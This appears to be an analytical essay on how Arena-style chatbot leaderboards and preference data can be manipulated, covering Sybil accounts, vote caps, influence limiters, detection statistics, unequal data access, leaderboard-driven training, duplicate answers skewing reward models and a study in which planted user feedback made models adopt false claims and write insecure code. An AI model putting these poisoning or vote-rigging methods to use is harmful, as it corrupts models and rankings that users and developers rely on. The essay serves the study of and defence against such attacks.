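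Promoting an established model on today's text board might take about 5,100 favorable votes, which would require 510 accounts if each were capped at ten votes per model. The cap would rarely affect honest users, because with 427 models on the board, someone would need more than 2,000 battles to meet an average model ten times. But adding 50 wins to a new model would require only five accounts. The cap would also allow many votes between other models. On the older board of 129 models, each account could cast 645 votes before reaching the cap on every model, so 32 accounts could cast 20,000 votes.

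The value of a cap on votes per account depends on how hard it is for one person to get many accounts. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a network without a central authority can't prevent one participant from posing as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. One such assumption is that all participants have equal computing resources, since a participant with more could do the work expected of several.

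Arena is a central authority for its own leaderboard, so it could in principle limit each person to one account. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. But the authority has to ensure that nobody gets two certificates, which in practice means checking people manually or in person. It also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Arena lets anyone compare two chatbots, and it would probably lose most of its voters if it asked for a passport. Asking for an email address would drive away fewer voters, but an attacker can get extra email addresses much more easily than extra passports.

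Arena might instead use the votes alone to decide which accounts to trust, for instance by giving more weight to accounts that agree with other trusted accounts. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no useful system of this kind can resist Sybil identities if it treats all accounts alike. In their proof, an attacker builds a fake copy of the whole community, in which every account has the same relationships as its original. A system that uses only those relationships must give the copy of the most respected member as much trust as the original. The proof doesn't apply if the system treats some accounts differently from the start. For example, Arena could begin by trusting a group of voters whose identities it has checked, then extend trust from them to other accounts.

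Even perfect identity checks would not prevent a provider from paying real people to vote, as Amazon sellers paid for reviews, but Arena's random pairing would slow these recruits down. At one battle a minute, a recruit would wait more than three hours on average to meet an established model once, but only about ten minutes to meet a new model that appeared in one in ten battles. The recruit could vote sincerely in the other battles and look like any other user.

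### Influence that voters have to earn

A fixed cap gives a careful voter with a long record the same influence as an account opened yesterday. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes an alternative, the influence limiter, which Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007. Each account starts with very little influence and gains more when its ratings prove useful.

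The method is designed for a recommender system, which uses other people's ratings to predict whether a particular user will like something. Each new rating changes the prediction. If the user later rates the item, the system can check whether each change made the prediction better or worse. It keeps a running total of these effects for each account and limits the influence of the account's next rating, so that the rating can't do more harm than the good the account has already done plus a small starting allowance.

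Suppose the site measures error as the squared difference between its prediction and the result, which is 1 if the user likes the item and 0 if not. It currently predicts 0.5, and a new account's rating would move that to 0.9. This change would reduce the error by 0.24 if the user likes the item and increase it by 0.56 if not. With a starting allowance of 0.01, the limiter lets the prediction move only to about 0.51. If the user likes the item, the error falls by about 0.01, which roughly doubles the account's allowance. After seven correct ratings like this one, the allowance reaches 0.63, and the eighth rating counts in full.

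A fake account can gain influence in the same way and then use it for a false rating, but only after improving the recommendations by almost as much as that rating can harm them. Its net harm can never exceed the starting allowance. To limit the total harm from n fake accounts to c, the site sets the allowance at c/n. In the example, an allowance of 0.01 would limit 1,000 fake accounts to a total harm of 10.

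This protection loses some information from honest users because the site partly ignores their early ratings. Resnick and Sami prove that the loss per honest rater grows no faster than the logarithm of n/c. In the example, protecting against ten times as many fake accounts would require only three or four more correct ratings before an account had full influence. Someone who rates hundreds of items would lose little, but someone who rates three and leaves would have almost no influence.

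They also prove that no other method can do much better in the worst case. A site needs many ratings from a person to tell whether they are informed or guessing at random, and until it has them, it must limit the influence of both kinds of rater. If an attacker can create unlimited fake accounts, the only safe system is one that ignores everyone's ratings.

The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating. An attacker might be able to do more harm by misleading the system about later predictions, and Resnick and Sami leave that problem open.

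The limiter would be difficult to use on Arena because only one user judges each pair of answers, so there is usually no later result to check a vote against. The site could instead check whether an account's votes predict how other people later vote on the same two models. But honest votes predict poorly when the models are closely matched. When the better model wins 58 percent of the time, as the first-place model did against the 20th in March 2026, it takes about 240 votes to distinguish an honest voter from a random clicker with reasonable confidence. The limiter would therefore lose much more honest information than in the example.

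The method would also treat disagreement as error. If most users like long, friendly answers, a lawyer who keeps choosing short, accurate ones would earn little influence. A recommender can avoid this by making separate predictions for people with different tastes, but an overall leaderboard combines everyone's votes into one score per model.

### What changes when the site picks the pairs

Selective voting is easier to spot on Arena than on a review site, where users choose what to review. Someone who posts a single five-star review of a friend's restaurant looks much like a satisfied customer, and the site has no record of the other restaurants that person visited but didn't review. Arena chooses both models and records every battle, including those in which the user didn't vote, so an account that votes only when one particular model appears stands out.

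Random pairing also allows a more direct test than the one based on the probability of a whole series. The site can count how often an account chooses each model. Suppose an account meets a model in 20 battles that honest users would split evenly. The chance that an honest user would choose it all 20 times is about one in a million. But about 2 percent of honest users would choose it at least 15 times, so an attacker could stop at 15 and pass a test that flags the most extreme 1 percent. An honest user would choose the model about ten times, so the test would halve the value of each account by reducing the extra wins it can add from ten to five.

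The site could detect more by analyzing accounts in groups, if it knew which ones were working together. Among 100,000 honest accounts with 20 such battles each, about 2,000 would favor the model at least 15 times by chance. An investigator who picked out those accounts after seeing their votes could mistake them for a conspiracy. The same selection bias makes the best of many variants look better than it is. The site needs separate evidence, such as shared internet addresses or similar prompts, to group the accounts before it counts their votes.

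Punishing the beneficiary is also riskier on Arena than on a review site. When an Irish hotel executive solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on the hotel's page and removed reviews of other hotels in the same group. Mayzlin and colleagues use this case to explain why large owners have more to lose from fake reviews. A leaderboard could penalize all of a provider's models, which might deter large companies. But the votes might have come from a fan or a gambler who has no model on the leaderboard, or from a competitor trying to get the provider punished. Without evidence that the provider was involved, it would be safer to remove the votes without penalizing its other models.

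The site can also look for a campaign without identifying anyone, by comparing a model's score among long-standing accounts with its score among new ones. A large gap would justify a closer look, although newcomers may have different tastes. With 2,000 votes in each group, the gap would have to reach about 22 points to stand out from noise. To detect a campaign that shifts a score by 4 points, enough to change the leader in late 2026, the site would need about 58,000 votes from each group.

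## Gaining from volume in preference data

A voting campaign changes Arena's ranking directly. Battles also record what people asked and which answers they liked, and developers can train their next models on this data. A provider can gain by collecting more of it than its rivals. Separately, someone can add slanted or repetitive material to the data a model learns from. Providers routinely collect data by taking part in Arena, while the evidence about adding material comes from experiments.

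### How a provider collects more prompts

When a provider runs a model on its own servers, it receives and can keep every prompt that Arena sends to that model. The provider doesn't automatically see the votes, which users cast on Arena's site, but Arena shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers gets less. In early 2025, according to Singh and colleagues, such a developer could use the public data or ask for 20 percent of the data from its own model's battles.

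Submitting more variants brings a provider more prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts slightly more than tripled, from 5.9 percent to 19.4 percent. The April 2026 policy limits this growth because private variants can't be matched against each other and can appear in at most 80 percent of battles. About 13 variants at 6 percent each would reach that limit.

Arena also decides how often each model appears. Singh and colleagues define a model's sampling rate as the percentage of a day's battles that include it, and they estimated this rate from the same sample they used to count private variants. The highest daily rate for a single model was 34 percent at both Google and OpenAI, 22 percent at xAI, 17.9 percent at Meta and 3.3 percent at Reka.

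These peaks overstate the usual rates. The sample contained only about 150 battles a day, so the daily rates are noisy, and taking the highest of some 39 introduces selection bias, just as taking the best of many variants' scores does. A model with a steady rate of 10 percent would typically show a peak of about 15 percent. But noise of that size can't explain a tenfold difference between OpenAI and Reka.

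Arena doesn't deny the difference. It shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience, and it notes that the biggest labs often have several of them. Its current policy also allows extra battles for new models. Singh and colleagues would prefer a method that Arena's founders proposed in 2024, which favors the pairs whose results are most uncertain. That would improve the ranking faster, but users would see weak answers more often.

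Arena also reweights votes to keep differences in sampling rates from biasing scores. This answers the complaint about scores but not the one about unequal access to data. Even if reweighting works perfectly, a provider whose model appears in 30 percent of battles receives ten times as many prompts as one whose model appears in 3 percent.

A model stops collecting prompts when Arena retires it. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The site had retired about 88 percent of open-weight models and 80 percent of proprietary ones, so about 12 percent of open-weight models were still collecting prompts, compared with 20 percent of proprietary ones.

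Retiring a model can also affect the ranking, because its score reflects the prompts people wrote while it was active. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task, with users gradually moving from one task to the other. Removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking. They invented the win rates, so the simulation shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

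### Who received the data

Singh and colleagues used the number of battles each model had played to estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of Arena's data and Google 19.2 percent. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received an estimated 62.8 percent, 68 times the combined share of a group of academic and nonprofit laboratories that included Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI.

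The estimates probably understate how many prompts the largest companies saw. Each battle sends the same prompt to two models, but the shares of all models add up to 100 percent, so they seem to be shares of model appearances rather than of prompts. If Arena paired models without regard to company, OpenAI's 20.4 percent of appearances would put at least one of its models in about 37 percent of battles, and Google would be in about 35 percent. Many of those prompts would have gone to both companies.

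Arena objected to a different number, the 8.8 percent of the data that an early version of the paper attributed to open-source models. Arena replied that this left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and put the share for all open models at 40.9 percent. The later version lists 8.9 percent for 41 fully open-source models and 29.7 percent for 83 open-weight ones. The total of 38.6 percent is close to Arena's figure, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about which models to call open.

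Proprietary models received the other 61.4 percent, partly because there were so many of them. If the three groups make up the 243 models in the audit, 119 were proprietary, and the average proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average open-source one. This advantage is much smaller than the 68-to-1 ratio. The largest companies were far ahead mainly because they had many popular models on the site at once.

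### What the extra data is worth

Past prompts help a provider only if future prompts resemble them. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-prompt conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about 20 percent of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3 percent of December's prompts appeared again, word for word, in January.

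The mix of prompts also changes, which makes recent data more valuable than old data. The share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1 percent to 15.7 percent by December 2024. A provider with current data could see that its next model needed better Russian, while one relying on an old public release might not.

To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. They made three versions, each fine-tuned on about 166,000 examples and differing only in the share that came from Arena. They used GPT-4o to judge each version against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's team had selected from its users' questions. They also tested the three versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

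| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, rising by 112 percent. On Arena's scale, the same change would equal about 200 points, more than three times the gap between first and 20th place in March 2026. About three quarters of the gain came from the first 30 percent of Arena data.

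Arena rejected the claim that its data could produce a gain of 112 percent on the leaderboard. The gain was measured on ArenaHard, which Arena considers unrepresentative of the live site because it uses a fixed set of questions and an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6 percent correlation with Arena's.

That correlation supports a weaker conclusion than they draw from it. It shows that ArenaHard puts models in nearly the same order as Arena's voters do, but most of those models weren't trained on data chosen to resemble ArenaHard. Fine-tuning could raise a model's score from the AI judge without pleasing human voters as much. The experiment also used a small model that started well behind its opponent. A leading provider has probably trained on similar conversations already and would gain much less. Training on Arena data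 very likely raises a model's Arena score, but nobody has measured by how many points.

The MMLU scores are weak evidence that the improvement was specific to Arena. They show no clear trend, and the version with the most Arena data did better than the one with 30 percent. A model learns most of what MMLU tests before fine-tuning, so better answers to ordinary questions might not affect the score. People who don't use Arena could compare the three versions on their own questions, which would be more informative.

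A provider can benefit from the conversations without training on them. As Singh and colleagues point out, it can use them to decide how much Russian or mathematics to include in its training data, or to generate artificial examples that resemble them. Either would be hard for an outsider to detect.

### Training for the leaderboard

A provider also has to decide how much to spend on improving its rank rather than its model more generally. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyzes this decision as a game. Each model has an underlying capability, and its developer chooses how much extra training to give it for one benchmark. Extra training raises the score, but by less and less. The developer pays for the training and receives a reward that depends on the model's rank.

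An equilibrium is a set of choices that no developer would want to change after learning what the others had chosen. Chen and colleagues prove that if this game has an equilibrium, nobody does any extra training and the ranking matches capability. They assume that a stronger model needs less extra training than a weaker one to reach a given score, so its developer can defend its place for less money. Extra training that doesn't change anyone's rank wastes money.

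But there may be no equilibrium. Suppose model A is slightly stronger than model B, first place is worth $5 million more than second, and B's developer could overtake A by spending $1 million. If neither developer spends anything, B's has a reason to start. A's developer then spends enough to regain the lead, B's spends more, and so on until retaking the lead would cost B's developer more than $5 million. B's developer then stops spending, so A's can stop too. But once both have stopped, B's developer can again take first place for $1 million.

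In general, no equilibrium exists if any developer can overtake the model directly above its own for less than the higher rank is worth. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main danger is constant spending on small gains in rank, rather than a stable ranking in the wrong order. They expect this most where scores are close together. Developers at the top of Arena, where places are about three points apart, should be strongly tempted to spend this way.

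Their remedy, tune-before-test, is for the organizer to give every model the same extra training for the benchmark before testing it, so that a developer who has already done some gains little from it. Chen and colleagues tried this with five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on a test of common-sense reasoning. Without shared training, 18 further training steps were enough to change a rank. After 3,000 shared steps, it would take an estimated 384,668. This estimate is extrapolated from curves fitted to the first 3,000 steps, so it is best read as a rough sign that changing a rank would take impractically many steps.

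A small amount of shared training may be enough to remove the incentive to overtake a stronger model if that model also learns faster. In one calculation, the stronger model learns three times as fast, the weaker model needs about 14 units of training to overtake it, and the higher rank is worth 1,000 units to the weaker model's developer. Four units of shared training would then remove the incentive. If both models learned at the same speed, about 73 units would be needed under the same formula.

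The remedy would be hard to apply to Arena. An organizer can't retrain a closed model without its developer's cooperation, and Arena has no fixed task to train for. Giving all providers the same recent conversations at the same time would be a partial substitute, because those with enough staff and computers could then prepare equally. The analysis also leaves out random error in the scores. On Arena, a provider might train for a higher rank and miss it by chance, or get it by chance without training.

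Rewarding scores instead of ranks would make the competition steadier but not necessarily less wasteful. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French language models, includes a game in which developers choose how much benchmark data to mix into their training. Each developer's reward rises in proportion to how far it exceeds the others' average, and falls with lost general ability and the risk of getting caught. Because the others' choices only shift that average, they don't change a developer's best choice. If that choice is to train on benchmark data, everyone does so, and they all lose general ability and risk getting caught without anyone getting ahead.

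Many benchmarks combine several datasets, so a developer also has to choose which ones to train on. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares this to bribing voters in an election and calculates how many datasets a developer would need to train on to reach the top. Arena has no such list of datasets, but a provider can still concentrate on the categories where its model does badly.

Some evidence suggests that developers do concentrate on their weaknesses. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) used data from Arena and OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Developers improved more in categories where they trailed competitors, but they kept some of their distinctive strengths. The leading models also became closer in overall performance.

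This pattern could come from training for Arena, but ordinary competition for customers would also produce it. Raman and colleagues don't assume that developers target any particular public leaderboard. Whatever the cause, every way of gaining a few points becomes more valuable as the top of the leaderboard gets more crowded.

Singh and colleagues think providers probably use Arena's data to improve their rank, but they don't document a case. The closest documented example is the conversational version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta tuned in a way that Arena's voters liked, but this example doesn't show that Meta used Arena's data to do so.

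### How duplicates change a reward model

Someone who adds material to a training set may not own the model that learns from it. The effect of that material depends on how developers use preference data. Many train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Developers fit a reward model much as Arena fits its scores, with answers in place of AI models. The data consists of pairs of answers and a person's choice between them. The reward model computes a number from the text of each answer, and that number serves as the answer's strength in the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers usually add a small penalty for extreme values. Because the reward model works from text, it can also score answers that nobody has voted on.

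If everyone has the same tastes, a duplicate answer adds evidence about an existing answer but doesn't change the true order. A duplicate can change the order when tastes differ. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang give an example with three groups of people and three answers. They also ran an experiment with similar groups, in which the answers were descriptions of Paris that focused on romance, art or food.

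Forty percent of people like romance best and food least, 30 percent like food best and art least, and the other 30 percent like art best and romance least. If people compare each pair 100 times, romance beats art 64 times, art beats food 64 times, and food beats romance 55 times. The table shows the total wins before and after someone adds a second, identical food answer.

| Answer | Wins in 200 comparisons, one food answer | Wins in 300 comparisons, two food answers |
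|---|---|---|
| Romance | 109 | 154 |
| Art | 100 | 164 |
| Food | 91 | 141 each |

When people compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards follow the order of these totals. The duplicate food answer moves art from second place to first, although nobody has changed their mind, because art gains 64 wins against it and romance gains only 45. A chatbot trained with this reward model would tend to write about art.

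Duplicating the food answer didn't help food. Someone who wanted to promote art would have to know to duplicate food, which requires knowing how people's tastes differ. Duplicates can therefore distort a reward model by accident more easily than someone can use them to promote a chosen answer. Developers often use AI models to write the answers that people compare, and those answers can be very similar.

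### Giving duplicates less weight

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. Their method represents each answer as a point in a space where similar texts are close together. An answer's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other answer, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

Suppose romance, art and food each start with a third of the weight. Two identical food answers then split food's third and get a sixth each. Beating both counts the same as beating the single food answer did, so romance leads again. The proof also shows that the rewards barely change if an added answer is close enough to an existing one and people rate similar answers similarly.

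A less exact copy can still take some weight from other answers. In one illustration, an answer has 37.5 percent of the weight before a near-copy is added, and the two together have 42 percent afterward. Someone could try to exploit this by adding answers that are worded differently but would appeal to the same people, so the protection depends on a good measure of similarity.

For the Paris experiment, Procaccia and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and simulate the three groups of people. They trained reward models on 1,000 comparisons, then on another 1,000 from a set that also included descriptions of restaurants, near-copies of the ones about food. The topic with the highest reward changed from romance to art under the standard method, while the rewards stayed roughly the same under the weighted method.

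This example used one question and simulated voters, and was chosen to show the problem clearly. Procaccia and colleagues say that it doesn't show how common such duplicates are in real training data. Singh and colleagues note that Arena removes duplicates from its public data before release, which gives the data some protection. That helps with repeated prompts, but 20 similar models can still give nearly the same answer to 20 different prompts.

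Stable rewards can also be wrong. Suppose everyone in one population prefers answer Y to answer X by odds of 2 to 1. In a second population, half prefer Y by 100 to 1 and half prefer X by about 2 to 1. Both populations choose X a third of the time, so their votes look identical, but people in the second like Y much more on average. Procaccia and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that no method can always recover people's average preferences from their choices. Weighting duplicates does not correct this distortion, though it prevents another.

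Fleisig and colleagues warn that if someone floods a leaderboard with prompts that suit one model, any later test built from those prompts will also favor similar models. ArenaHard, for example, is a test built entirely from prompts by Arena's users.

### Planted feedback

Developers also collect feedback from their own customers, who can mark an answer as good or bad. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a user could change a model through dishonest feedback alone. The researchers trained two open-weight models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary and planted feedback. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for one of them, Zephyr-7B, with 200 planted ratings among 2,000.

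| Planted content | Choices of the planted option in two-option questions | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about an invented animal | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | Little effect; 16% with 5,000 planted ratings among 10,000 |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Little effect with up to 2,000 planted ratings |
| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

The results for the invented animal are weaker than they look. Random guessing between two options would pick the false one half the time, so a rate of 51 percent means the model had lost its correct belief more than it had acquired a false one. When Hillel and colleagues asked directly what the animal was, the model usually answered as it had before the training. The code result is more worrying because the model wrote insecure programs without having to choose between two options. The researchers suggest that making a model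 favor something it can already do is easier than making it believe something new.

Control over the training data had a much larger effect than control over feedback. When Hillel and colleagues put their false examples into the training set, the model chose the false claim 97 percent of the time and repeated it in 93 percent of open-ended answers. When they used a different training method that learned from users' feedback, they put the effect at 11 percent in two-option questions and 5 percent in open-ended answers.

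Ordinary ratings did little to dilute the planted ones. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 percent of the time. The number of planted ratings mattered more than their share of the total. On a leaderboard, each later honest vote on a promoted model moves its score back toward the right value, but most honest feedback in training is about other subjects, so Hillel and colleagues think it does nothing to correct the false claim.

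This means a service with more users isn't automatically safer. If a few hundred ratings can change what a model writes about one narrow subject, the number needed may not grow much as the service does. The result is less certain for leading commercial models, which are far larger and may have filters that the researchers couldn't test.

Hillel and colleagues ran the experiments on their own copies of the models and contacted major AI companies about the weakness. They demonstrated an attack but did not document anyone using it, including any provider trying to improve its rank. A provider might have a motive to damage a rival's model this way, but it would need access to the rival's feedback system and would have to change the model's answers on more than one narrow subject to affect thousands of different battles. Collecting more prompts for its own training is easier, and Arena's rules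 allow it.

If extra accounts are hard to get, a developer is better protected by limiting how many ratings each account can contribute on the same subject than by collecting more honest feedback. Giving similar ratings less weight might also help, since planted ratings tend to repeat the same claim, but the weighting method for reward models hasn't been tested against deliberate attacks. Such weighting would also reduce the influence of honest users who independently report the same mistake.
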